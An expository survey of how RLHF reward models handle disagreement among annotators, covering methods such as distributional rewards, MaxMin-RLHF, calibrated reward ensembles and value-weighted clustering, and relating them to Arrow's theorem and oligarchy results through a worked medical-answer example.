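Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that would each split evenly on a question and that no statistical test on anonymous forced choices can tell apart. In the first, everyone has the same view but answers inconsistently. In the second, half the people firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form makes them choose. A developer might want to average out the inconsistency in the first case, personalise the assistant for the two camps in the second, and have the assistant ask the user in the third.

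Asking the same person the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from inconsistency. In the medical example, two thirds of answers favor A over B, so two annotators picked at random disagree about 44% of the time. If the disagreement comes from the three groups, annotators never change their answers when they see the question again. If everyone instead chooses A with probability two thirds, annotators also contradict themselves about 44% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these two rates, disagreement between people and self-contradiction, measures exactly how much people's settled views vary. They assume that a person's two answers are independent given that person's views, so the gap would overstate this variation if people remembered their first answers and repeated them.

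Letting annotators abstain reveals how many have no preference. In simulations that Saravanan and colleagues built to match their theory, a rule that used only anonymous choices picked the right one of the three responses little more often than chance. Adding repeated questions and abstentions made all three recoverable.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* examines what a developer could learn by asking each person two different questions. It represents each answer being compared as a list of features and each person as a list of weights on those features. Suppose half of one population wants more caution, half wants less, and nobody cares about length. In a second population, people split the same way over length, and nobody cares about caution. Every comparison splits evenly in both populations, as it would if nobody cared about any feature. One choice per person therefore cannot show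 whether people are indifferent or evenly split, or what they disagree about.

Suppose each person instead compares two pairs of answers, and the answers in each pair differ only in caution. In the population divided over caution, people who choose the cautious answer once choose it again, while in the one divided over length, each choice is a coin toss. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights. One comparison per person is enough if people also say whether their preference is strong, for almost any definition of "strong".

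These results require that utilities are linear in the features, that the developer can produce a pair of answers that differ in any chosen direction, and that everyone's weight vector has the same magnitude. Under these conditions, even one choice per person identifies the average weights, and therefore the answer with the highest average utility. Average utility could not be recovered in the 80% and 20% example, but that example has only one pair of answers, and its minority cares more than five times as much about the choice as the majority does. Equal magnitudes rule out a minority that cares more about everything. Whether one choice per person is enough to maximise average utility therefore depends partly on an assumption about how strongly people care relative to one another, which cannot be tested from their choices.

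### When the reward contradicts everyone

Real reward models compute rewards from features of the text, and this restriction can make them contradict a preference that every annotator shares. A Bradley–Terry fit that can set each answer's reward independently avoids this problem. If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats every other answer at least as often as y does, so x has the higher Borda score and gets the higher reward.

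Suppose the reward is a × detail + b × caution. Two thirds of annotators care only about detail and want more of it, and one third care only about caution and want more of that. The data contain two kinds of comparison. In one, an answer has 1 more point of detail than its rival and 2 fewer points of caution. In the other, an answer has 2 more points of detail and 3 fewer of caution. The more detailed answer wins two thirds of the time in both, so the best fit makes both reward gaps equal to log 2:

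a − 2b = log 2 and 2a − 3b = log 2.

The only solution is a = b = −log 2. The fitted reward penalises both detail and caution, although no annotator dislikes either. If one answer has more of both than another, every annotator prefers it, but the reward model scores it lower. Adding unanimous comparisons of this kind would not correct the error if they made up only one comparison in a thousand.

A reward with a = 3 and b = 1 would agree with the majority on all of these comparisons. But it would predict that the more detailed answer wins 73% of the time in one kind of comparison and 95% in the other, when the true figure is 67% in both. The fitting procedure does not produce this reward because it is designed to match the size of each majority, and with only two adjustable numbers it can do that only by predicting the wrong winner in other comparisons.

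Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that minimising any of a broad family of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, can produce a reward that contradicts a preference every annotator shares. This can happen even when annotators compare every pair equally often and each annotator's preferences are linear in the same features as the reward. They also designed a rule that always respects unanimity in this setting, but the rule chooses a ranking position by position instead of minimising a loss.

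Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extended the result to more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. In their account, the fit uses most of the reward's limited flexibility to match comparisons that are common or involve large differences. For linear rewards, they show that the fit respects unanimous preferences again in an idealised case where the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences are all equally large. The comparisons in the detail-and-caution example point in almost the same direction, so they determine the reward poorly. Even with ideal coverage, the reward can contradict majority preferences.

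Hollender and Kraiczy consider unanimity more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because large numbers of annotators rarely all agree. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how often the failure occurs in small groups of people. Its data come from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. The five people in each group ranked four drafts. A linear Bradley–Terry reward with 768 features, fitted to 500 questions at a time, reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. A method that directly penalises reversals reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. With this number of features, a linear reward could therefore have agreed with nearly all of the majorities, and most of the reversals came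 from the way the standard method fits it. Neither the proofs nor this experiment cover large reward models that learn their features during training.

### How much do people disagree?

The error rates that Nasipuri and colleagues report imply that all five people in a group agreed on about a quarter of the pairs, and at least one person dissented on the rest. Five people choosing at random would all agree about 6% of the time, so the members of these groups had many preferences in common.

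In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each response, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Their ratings differed in 85% of cases. This figure overstates disagreement because a 4 and a 5 count as different, and three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time. The responses also came from a model without safety training and dealt with a contentious subject.

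Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. But people within the same group also disagreed. Agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the six groups that Ali and colleagues compared (women, men, liberals, conservatives, and Black and white participants), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Recording each annotator's demographic group would therefore recover only part of what pooling loses.

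Ali and colleagues also trained seven models on different versions of the toxicity ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing each response's ratings with the majority's view. Preserving disagreement may not explain the whole difference, because the full set contained about three times as many ratings.

These studies can measure disagreement only about the answers that people saw. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the Community Alignment dataset and compared 21 language models with 15,000 people in five countries. The models' answers reflected a much narrower range of preferences than the people expressed. If every candidate answer in the medical example were a version of B, annotators could disagree about the wording of the warnings, but nobody could show that they wanted a referral to a doctor.

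## How are vectors and sets of reward functions learned?

A developer who wants a trained system to represent disagreement can change what the reward model outputs or train several reward models. Researchers have developed four families of methods, which need different kinds of feedback. Each requires the developer to specify something before training starts.

| Family | What training produces | Feedback needed | Fixed beforehand |
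|---|---|---|---|
| A distribution per answer | A range of scores for each answer | Anonymous comparisons | The form of the distribution |
| A reward per group | Several reward functions | Several choices per person, or several people's choices per pair | The number of rewards, or a rule for when to stop adding them |
| A reward per value | One score per value, and weights for each cluster of people | Each person's overall choices and their judgments on each value | The list of values and a maximum number of clusters |
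| "Cannot compare" as an answer | A vector of scores | One of four labels per pair | The number of scores |

### A distribution of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning in the 2023 paper that linked RLHF to the Borda count. Their simplest version gives each answer x a mean score μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x), and predicts

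P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. A second version gives each answer a histogram over a fixed set of scores. It predicts the chance that a random draw from x's histogram exceeds one from y's, counting ties as half. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, as in the standard method. A wide distribution suggests that an answer's score depends on something missing from the data, such as who is judging it.

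One test used data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to extract unsafe answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored the unsafe answer higher about 25% of the time. Ranking answers by a very low percentile of their histograms, instead of by their means, cut this to about 13%. The method needs no group labels, and the spread of a histogram gives developers a reason for caution that a single score would hide.

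But the spread does not show who disagrees. For example, it does not show whether the minority that dislikes A is also the minority that dislikes B. The spread may also be wrong, because the formula treats the scores of two answers as independent draws even though the same person judges both. Suppose the model had learned the correct distributions in the medical example, with A worth 10, 1 or 5 and B worth 7, 10 or 2, each with probability one third. Independent draws would favour A over B only 39% of the time, but people actually favour A 67% of the time. Training on comparisons would therefore push the model away from the correct distributions.

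A later method varies the strength of preferences instead of the scores. Direct preference optimization uses a fixed number β to set how sharply choices respond to a gap in reward. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replaced it with a distribution that training learns along with the assistant:

P(x chosen over y) = the average of σ(β × (r(x) − r(y))) over β, with β always positive.

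The paper tested two forms of distribution on three preference datasets and reported a gain of 11.2 points in aggregate performance with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. On PRISM, a dataset built to capture differences in values, the method also predicted preferences better when every demographic subgroup counted equally. It needs no subgroup labels for training.

Because β is positive, the model still ranks the options in the same order for everyone. If it gives A a higher reward than B, it predicts that every person chooses A at least half the time. It would represent Group 2, which always chooses B, as having a weak preference for A. Imai and colleagues' model can therefore represent people who hold the same preferences with different strengths, but not people with opposite preferences.

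### One reward per group

Chakraborty and colleagues argued in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) that a single reward must misrepresent a diverse population. Suppose, for example, that a share η of annotators chooses x over y with probability p, and the rest do so with probability q. A single reward predicts the same probability for everyone. If it matches the pooled win rate, its error for the first group is (1 − η) × |p − q|, which is larger when the groups disagree more or when the first group is smaller. In the medical example, the prediction for A against B is two thirds, which is off by one third for groups 1 and 3 and by two thirds for group 2. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that such errors carry over to the trained assistant.

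Their method starts with several reward functions. It assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each reward to the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until the groups settle. Reinforcement learning then trains one assistant to maximise

the lowest expected reward of any group − λ × (distance from the assistant's earlier behaviour),

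where λ sets the size of the penalty. In their experiments, this raised win rates by more than 16% on average over standard RLHF, and by more than 33% for minority groups.

The developer does not need demographic labels but must know which choices came from the same person and choose the number of groups. With too few groups, the method can learn a ranking that nobody holds. In the medical example, group 1 ranks the answers A, B, C, D and group 3 ranks them C, A, B, D. If the method puts these two groups together, A always beats B, while choices between A and C and between B and C split evenly. The fitted reward then ranks the answers A, C, B, D, which matches neither group. The method assigns someone who fits no group to whichever reward predicts their choices best, even if it predicts them poorly.

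Comparisons also leave each group's zero point undetermined. Adding 5 to all of group 3's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices, but it changes which group counts as worst off. In the table of utilities, C has the highest minimum. After the addition, B does, because its utilities for the three groups become 7, 10 and 7. A developer who trains for the worst-off group therefore needs something besides the comparisons to align the groups' scales.

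Drago and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues that treats each group's preferences as a separate objective. It learns a set of assistants in which none is better than another for one group without being worse for some other group. In a 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate each user's mix of a few shared reward components from a handful of choices, which suits people who fall between groups. They warn, however, that personalisation could narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

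### Ensembles that match the vote shares

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, dispensed with groups altogether. They train a small set of reward functions r₁, …, r_k with weights α₁, …, α_k that add up to 1. Each reward votes for whichever answer it scores higher. The set is perfectly calibrated if, for every pair of answers,

total weight of the rewards that score x above y = share of people who prefer x to y.

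The calibration error is the average squared difference between the two sides. An ensemble with one reward per annotator would have no error but would be far too large to use, while a much smaller one can still have a low error. If a developer could draw k annotators at random and use their true rewards, the squared error would average at most 1/(4k). For an average error of 0.01, equivalent to being about 10 percentage points off, 25 rewards would be enough, however large the population was. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of this form. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with every vote share known.

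Many different populations can produce the same vote shares, so the rewards in a calibrated ensemble need not belong to real groups. The medical example is an exception. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three majorities in the cycle. The majorities' shares add up to 2, so the rankings in a perfectly calibrated ensemble must agree with two majorities on average, which means each must agree with exactly two. Only the three groups' own rankings do, and each must have a weight of one third. Although no single reward can represent the cycle, its vote shares are therefore enough to identify all three rankings, but not how strongly anyone feels.

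In practice, the method builds the ensemble one reward at a time. It first fits a reward to the vote shares. It then calculates the remaining error for each pair,

e(x, y) = actual share preferring x − share predicted by the ensemble,

and trains the next reward to minimise the average of (e(x, y) − σ(r(x) − r(y)))². Finally, it refits all the weights and repeats the process until the error on held-out data stops falling.

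This shortcut can add a reward that contradicts every group. Suppose the first reward ranks the medical answers A, B, C, D. It overstates support for A over B and for B over C by one third, and for A over C by two thirds, so training pushes the second reward to rank C above B and B above A, an order no group holds. The first reward already predicts every comparison with D correctly, so e is zero for those pairs. If the data contain both orders of each pair equally often, the objective favours a tie between D and each of the other answers, which puts D in the middle and above A. Refitting the weights limits the effect on the vote shares, but an assistant trained on the second reward alone would favour refusing over answering in full, which every group would dislike.

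Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight rewards on four datasets, starting from versions of Llama-3-8B. The datasets contained 3,217 to 263,256 comparisons, with average majorities of 63% to 84%. In the largest dataset, other models' scores stood in for human annotators. On held-out prompts, two to four rewards were enough to beat the lowest error that any single reward could achieve by voting, and the gains levelled off at about six. The rewards in each ensemble also ranked new answers differently, though they differed least on the smallest dataset, which consisted of summaries.

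That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because it counts a single reward as a full vote for one answer in each pair, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward predicts probabilities. In the medical example, a Bradley–Terry reward predicts one half where the true share is two thirds, a squared error of 0.03 per disputed pair, while a full vote has an error of at least 0.11. The benchmark counts votes because an assistant's behaviour after training depends largely on how its reward orders the answers, and even a Bradley–Terry reward with good probabilities produces only one assistant.

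The method requires several people to judge each pair and a record of how they split, not just the majority's choice. It doesn't require annotators' identities or the number of groups. With only a few annotators per pair, the recorded shares are noisy. If the true share is two thirds, using four annotators adds 0.056 to the measured squared error on average, even for a perfect ensemble.

The ensemble may leave out unusual views. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove outliers, meaning rewards that disagree with the population much more often than the best possible reward does, and prove a limit on how much this can worsen calibration. They intend to exclude extreme views that most annotators would strongly reject. But suppose 95% of people prefer one answer in every pair and 5% prefer the other. The minority's reward disagrees with a randomly chosen person 95% of the time, compared with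 5% for the majority's reward. Removing the minority's reward adds only 0.0025 to the squared error. The method could therefore remove a harmless minority view as well as a dangerous one, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the minority wants.

### One reward per value

Groups may disagree about how much each value matters while agreeing on what the values mean. Two people can both recognise that an answer is cautious, although only one of them wants caution. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this distinction. They learn one reward Rᵢ for each value, shared by everyone, and a set of weights for each cluster of people. The reward for cluster c is

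R_c = w_c1 × R₁ + … + w_cm × R_m, where the weights are positive and add up to 1.

Each person compares pairs of behaviours several times, once overall and once for each value. The method has two nested objectives. It first chooses the value rewards that agree best with people's judgments about each value. Given those, it chooses the clusters and weights that minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

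Representativeness is the average share of a person's overall preferences that their cluster predicts correctly. Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree, so the formula discourages near-duplicate clusters.

Training starts from a fixed set of comparisons and then repeats three steps. First, the system tries out behaviours using the current clusters' weights and asks some people to compare them. Next, it moves each person to the cluster that best predicts their choices and updates the value rewards and weights. Finally, it trains a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so that each cluster gets its own behaviour. The new comparisons matter because a reward fitted only to old ones can fail on new behaviour. A version trained without them produced what Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call "incompetent policies" in both of their test environments.

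All the people in these tests were simulated. In the first environment, 15 firefighters balanced following professional best practices against saving lives at all costs. The method predicted 96.8% of their overall preferences, compared with 92.2% for an earlier method that learns value rewards without learning clusters. In the second, 28 car users balanced speed of arrival, safety and comfort, and the method predicted 90.8% of their overall preferences, compared with 89.0% for the earlier method. The firefighters had five sets of weights, but the method found only four clusters in eight of ten runs. The car users had 14 sets of weights, which the method grouped into four to six clusters. A person whose priorities lie between two clusters therefore gets behaviour suited to the closer cluster.

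The developer has to supply the list of values, and if the list is too short, it can be impossible to represent a group's preferences. Suppose the list for the medical example contained only informativeness and caution. Each group's weights would then reduce to one number, the weight on informativeness. As that weight rises from 0 to 1, any two answers can swap places at most once. So if one group disagrees with the other two about a pair of answers, its weight must be the highest or the lowest of the three. Group 2 disagrees with the others about A and B, group 3 about B and C, and group 1 about A and C. All three groups would therefore need the highest or lowest weight, which is impossible. No weights can reproduce all three rankings, however the answers score on the two values. Two scores are enough to reproduce the unanimity order, but this method must also reproduce each group's ranking.

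The weights are also hard to interpret. Doubling every caution score and halving caution's weight relative to the others leaves all preferences the same, so a weight of 0.7 on caution means little unless the scale of the scores is fixed. The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. It has no separate reward for someone who thinks caution means telling the patient everything, so it treats that person's judgments about caution as errors.

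### Letting people answer "cannot compare"

Asking people about every value separately takes a lot of their time. Drago and colleagues instead ask one question per pair of options and infer the vector of scores from the replies, which can be "equivalent" or "incomparable" as well as a preference for either option. They cite some behavioural evidence for letting people decline to choose. In a 2022 experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who could defer a choice chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

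Their model extends Bradley–Terry to d scores per option. Let δ be the list of d differences between the first option's scores and the second's. Each reply gets a number h:

- First better: h = (sum of δ) / 2
- Second better: h = −(sum of δ) / 2
- Equivalent: h = α
- Incomparable: h = γ × √d × (standard deviation of δ) + β

The probability of a reply is exp(h) divided by the sum of exp(h) over all four replies. The parameters α and β set how readily the person replies "equivalent" or "incomparable", and γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict. This β is unrelated to the β in RLHF. With one score and without those two replies, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

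Suppose a reviewer judges the medical answers with all three groups' interests in mind. Comparing A with B gives δ = (3, −9, 3). These differences sum to only −3 but vary widely. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the reviewer says "incomparable" about 95% of the time. Comparing A with D gives δ = (10, 1, 4), and the reviewer chooses A about 98% of the time.

Any such model is harder to train than Bradley–Terry, whose loss is convex in the difference between scores and so has no suboptimal local minima where training can get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with four replies can have a convex loss for every reply and also meet some natural conditions: the most likely reply should favour an option that is far better on every score, be "equivalent" if the options are equal on every score, and be "incomparable" if each option is far better on some score.

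Suppose there are two scores, and the first option is better by t on one and worse by t on the other. The loss for a reply is the negative logarithm of its probability.

1. "Incomparable" must be the most likely of the four replies when t is very large, whether positive or negative. Its probability in both limits therefore exceeds one quarter, and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex function that approaches finite values in both directions must be constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability, p, for every t.
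2. At t = 0, "equivalent" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is less than one half. If the probability of "equivalent" approached a positive limit in either direction, convexity would make that limit at least as high as its probability at t = 0, and therefore higher than p. But "incomparable" must be more likely there, so the probability of "equivalent" must fall to zero in both directions.
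3. The two remaining replies then share a probability of 1 − p, which is more than one half, while each stays below p. Both therefore keep positive probabilities in both limits, and the argument in step 1 makes them constant too.
4. With three constant probabilities, the fourth is also constant. "Equivalent" would then have zero probability everywhere, including at t = 0, where it should be the most likely reply.

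In the model above, only the "incomparable" replies can make the loss non-convex, so training may stop at a suboptimal solution. Drago and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. Part of this bound shrinks with more data, but the rest is proportional to how often people reply "incomparable", however much data there is. The bound is therefore weakest where there is the most conflict to learn about.

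Even perfect training cannot recover every score. The formula uses only the sum and the spread of the differences, so any change to the scores that keeps both the same for every pair is undetectable. With two scores, the data don't determine which score is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well.

In the medical example, one of these replaces each group's utility for an answer with twice the answer's average utility across groups, minus the group's original utility. The differences between A and B change from (3, −9, 3) to (−5, 7, −5). Their sum is still −3 and their spread is the same, so the probabilities of all four replies don't change. But two groups prefer A under the original utilities, while two prefer B under the new ones. The labels therefore show that the groups conflict over A and B, but not which answer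 most groups prefer.

The model should also make a clear preference more likely than "incomparable" whenever one option is at least as good on every score and better on some. Drago and colleagues show that a suitable γ exists for two or three scores, but that for four or more, no γ satisfies both this requirement and the earlier conditions. Their results are mathematical, illustrated with a simulated grid world, and concern a single reviewer with several objectives. Using the model for groups means assuming that one reviewer can weigh every group's interests, and any group the reviewer overlooks has no score.

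### Does training average the rewards again?

A sceptic could object that keeping several rewards achieves nothing, because training an assistant combines them anyway. The objection is correct if the developer trains one assistant to maximise the weighted average of its expected rewards. The average of the expected rewards equals the expected value of the average reward, so

α₁ × E[r₁] + … + α_k × E[r_k] = E[α₁ × r₁ + … + α_k × r_k].

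The assistant would behave exactly as if the developer had averaged the rewards into one at the start. In the medical example, with equal weights and strong optimisation, it would nearly always give B.

The calibrated ensemble also averages during training, but over votes instead of rewards. For each pair of answers, the method adds up the weights of the reward functions that score each answer higher. Unlike averaged rewards, averaged votes can reproduce the majority cycle. Averaging votes preserves the disagreement in the learned representation, but it does not determine how the assistant behaves.

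Halpern and colleagues therefore train a separate assistant for each reward. If each assistant gives its group's favourite answer and the system picks an assistant at random for each request, users get A, B and C a third of the time each. The groups' expected utilities are then 6.67, 5.67 and 5.33, compared with 7, 10 and 2 if everyone gets B. The total falls from 19 to 17.67, but group 3 does much better.

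They can also miss a good compromise. Answer E is worth 6, 7 and 6 to the three groups, but it is no group's favourite, so none of the three assistants would give it. Groups 2 and 3 would prefer E every time over the random choice, and group 1 would lose only 0.67. Averaging the rewards would at least rank E equal to B.

The objection applies to the other families to different degrees. Ranking answers by their mean scores still involves averaging, which ranking them by a low percentile of their score distributions avoids. MaxMin-RLHF combines the groups differently, by training one assistant for the worst-off group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep a separate behaviour for each cluster. The objection applies most strongly to the vectors learned from four-way labels, because the sum of the scores is the only part the labels always identify. Drago and colleagues prove that the behaviour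 that maximises this sum still maximises it after any undetectable change to the scores, whereas the best behaviour for a particular group may not remain the best.

A developer who trains a set of assistants must still decide who gets which answer. Besides random choice, Halpern and colleagues suggest letting users pick the assistant that suits them, showing several answers side by side, or having a model combine the answers into one consensus statement. Combining the answers merges the groups' views again, but only after the assistants have answered separately.

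## Does leaving options unranked escape Arrow's theorem?

A developer can postpone choosing between groups by training a separate assistant for each, but a developer who wants one assistant for everybody needs an aggregation rule. Arrow's theorem limits rules that turn people's rankings into a complete social ranking. It does not apply to the unanimity order, which is incomplete because it leaves A, B and C unranked in the medical example. Whether this helps the developer depends on how much of Arrow's argument still holds without completeness.

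### Arrow's five conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem lists five conditions for an aggregation rule:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. If ties are allowed, three groups ranking four answers can produce 421,875 profiles.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
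- Independence (of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA): the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting fails only social ordering, because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count fails only independence. In the medical example, A and B both have a Borda score of 0.67. Suppose group 3 comes to like referrals less and changes its ranking from C, A, B, D to A, C, B, D. A's score rises to 0.78 while B's stays at 0.67, so A now ranks above B, although no group has changed how it ranks those two answers against each other.

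### How one person ends up deciding

A common proof of Arrow's theorem looks at which coalitions, or sets of people, can force a result. A coalition is decisive on A over B if the rule ranks A above B whenever all its members prefer A, whatever everyone else prefers. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) arranges this proof to make the role of each condition clear. It assumes a slightly stronger form of independence than Arrow did, but the version below needs only his.

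The first step shows that winning one contested pair makes a coalition decisive on every pair. Suppose the members prefer A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and the rule ranks A above B. By independence, it must do so whenever people divide over A and B this way. Now take a profile in which the members rank the answers A, B, C, while everyone else puts B first and ranks A and C in any order. The rule ranks A above B because people divide over them as before, and B above C because everyone prefers B to C. By transitivity, it ranks A above C. Everyone else could have ranked A and C either way, so the coalition is decisive on A over C.

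That argument replaced B, the lower option in the pair, with C. A similar argument replaces A, the upper option, with B. Suppose the members rank the answers B, A, C, and everyone else puts A last. The rule ranks B above A, because everyone does, and A above C, because the coalition is decisive on that pair. It therefore ranks B above C, however the others rank those two. Alternating the two replacements extends the coalition's power to B over A, then C over A, C over B and finally A over B. The same replacements extend it to pairs that include D.

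The second step shrinks the coalition. Weak Pareto makes the coalition of all people decisive. Take any decisive coalition with at least two members and divide it into two parts. The rule must handle every profile, so consider what it does with the rankings from the medical example. Let one part of the coalition rank the answers as group 1 does (A, B, C, D), the other part as group 2 does (B, C, A, D), and everyone outside the coalition as group 3 does (C, A, B, D). The whole coalition prefers B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. What it does with A settles which part is decisive:

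1. If the rule ranks A above C, it sides with the people who have group 1's ranking against everyone else. By the first step, they are decisive on every pair.
2. If the rule does not rank A above C, it must rank C at least as high as A, because its ranking is complete. B ranks above C, so B also ranks above A. Only the people with group 2's ranking prefer B to A, so they are decisive on every pair.

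Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive. Repeatedly halving a coalition of a million people leaves one person after at most 20 rounds, and that person is a dictator. If each stakeholder group counts as a single voter, the dictator is one of the groups.

### Where the proof needs completeness

The proof uses completeness only once, to conclude that a rule which does not rank A above C must rank C at least as high as A. A rule that allows gaps can rank B above C and leave A unranked relative to both. Neither part of the coalition then decides a contested pair, so the proof cannot split the coalition any further.

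One such rule is the unanimity order of groups 1 and 2, which ignores group 3. It ranks B above C, because both groups do, and leaves A unranked against B and C. Groups 1 and 2 are decisive together but not alone.

The first step of the proof still works, since it relies on transitivity, independence and weak Pareto. This is enough to prevent power from spreading very far. Endriss and Grandi show that when two coalitions are decisive, the people who belong to both are decisive by themselves. To see why, suppose people rank the answers as follows:

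| Who | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of both coalitions | A, B, C |
| Members of the first only | C, A, B |
| Members of the second only | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, B, A |

Everyone in the first coalition prefers A to B, and everyone in the second prefers B to C, so the rule ranks A above B and B above C. It must therefore rank A above C, although only people who belong to both coalitions prefer A to C. Those people are decisive because the rule follows their preference when everyone else has the opposite one. The two coalitions must share at least one member, because otherwise the rule would rank A above C when everyone prefers C to A.

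With finitely many people, repeating this argument leads to a smallest decisive coalition, which is part of every other decisive coalition. Each member of it has a veto. Suppose a member prefers A to B but the rule ranks B above A. If nobody is indifferent, the people who prefer B have won a contested pair, so they form a decisive coalition that excludes this member, which is impossible. (Ties require one more step.)

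### Oligarchies instead of dictators

Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, showed that if the social ranking must be transitive but may leave some options unranked, any rule that meets Arrow's domain, Pareto and independence conditions has an oligarchy, which may be a single dictator. Whenever all members of the oligarchy strictly prefer one option to another, the rule ranks that option higher. Whenever two members have opposite strict preferences, the rule leaves the pair unranked.

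The rule cannot tie two options that members of the oligarchy disagree about, because a small improvement to one option would break the tie. Suppose groups 1 and 2 belong to the oligarchy, group 1 prefers A to B, group 2 prefers B to A, and the rule ties them. Add B+, a version of B with a clumsy sentence fixed. Everyone prefers B+ to B, so the rule ranks B+ above B and, by transitivity, above A. But group 1 still prefers A to B+ and can veto that ranking. Leaving A and B unranked avoids this conflict, because A and B+ can then be unranked too.

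In 1969, Amartya Sen had avoided Arrow's result in a different way, by keeping the social ranking complete but requiring only strict preference to be transitive. A could then tie with B, and B with C, without A tying with C. Arrow had defended full transitivity by arguing that a collective choice should not depend on the order in which people consider the options. Charles Plott later showed that, for a complete ranking, transitive strict preference is enough to prevent this dependence. Sen's Pareto extension rule ranks one option above another if the first Pareto-dominates the second, and otherwise ties them. In the medical example, A ties with both B and B+, even though B+ ranks above B.

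Sen did not find this rule attractive, but Allan Gibbard proved, in a paper written in 1969–70 and published only in 2014, that every rule of this kind has an oligarchy whose members' disagreements produce ties. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, explain how these results are related. Weymark proved that an oligarchy exists even if the social ranking may leave some pairs unranked and only its strict preferences are transitive. Adding completeness gives Gibbard's theorem, adding full transitivity instead gives the oligarchy theorem for rankings with unranked pairs, and adding both gives Arrow's dictator.

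| | Social ranking may have gaps | Social ranking must be complete |
|---|---|---|
| Only strict preference is transitive | An oligarchy whose members have vetoes | An oligarchy whose disagreements produce ties (Gibbard) |
| The whole ranking is transitive | An oligarchy whose disagreements leave pairs unranked (Weymark) | A dictator (Arrow) |

A developer can choose who belongs to the oligarchy, but if the rule must treat everyone alike, the oligarchy has to include everybody. Weymark showed that if the rule must also rank every option above those it Pareto-dominates, only the unanimity order remains. The corresponding conditions in Sen's setting leave only the Pareto extension rule.

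### The price of a veto for everyone

In the medical example, any rule that meets the conditions of Weymark's theorem and treats the three groups alike must leave A, B and C unranked. The developer can therefore use it only to rule out D, which every group already ranks last. An oligarchy of groups 1 and 2 would also rule out C, but C is group 3's favourite answer, and group 3 would have no say.

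The unanimity order can still rule out some answers when there are many candidates. For example, it would eliminate B once B+ was available. But if the voters are individuals, a single voter can change the result. One user in a million who ranks D first is enough to make all four answers undominated.

Duddy and Piggins report that Gibbard considered oligarchy "a terrible way to govern a large group". In his view, a small oligarchy is undemocratic and a large one is likely to be paralysed because its members will rarely agree.

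Duddy and Piggins propose a milder form of incompleteness. Their proportional rule treats "society prefers A to B" as true to a degree, roughly the share of people who prefer A, instead of either ranking the pair or leaving it unranked. In the medical example, A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each to degree 2/3, while A, B and C are each preferred to D to degree 1. Everyone has a weak veto, since a single dissenter can keep a degree from reaching 1 but cannot force it down to 0.

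These degrees satisfy a form of transitivity. If shares p and q of people hold two preferences, at least p + q − 1 of them must hold both. In the medical example, at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of people must therefore prefer A to C, and exactly 1/3 do. The proportional rule fails a stricter form, which would require the degree for A over C to be at least 2/3, the lower of the other two degrees. Duddy and Piggins prove that the choice of condition matters. If two partly true preferences must always combine into one that is at least partly true, each member of the oligarchy again has a full veto.

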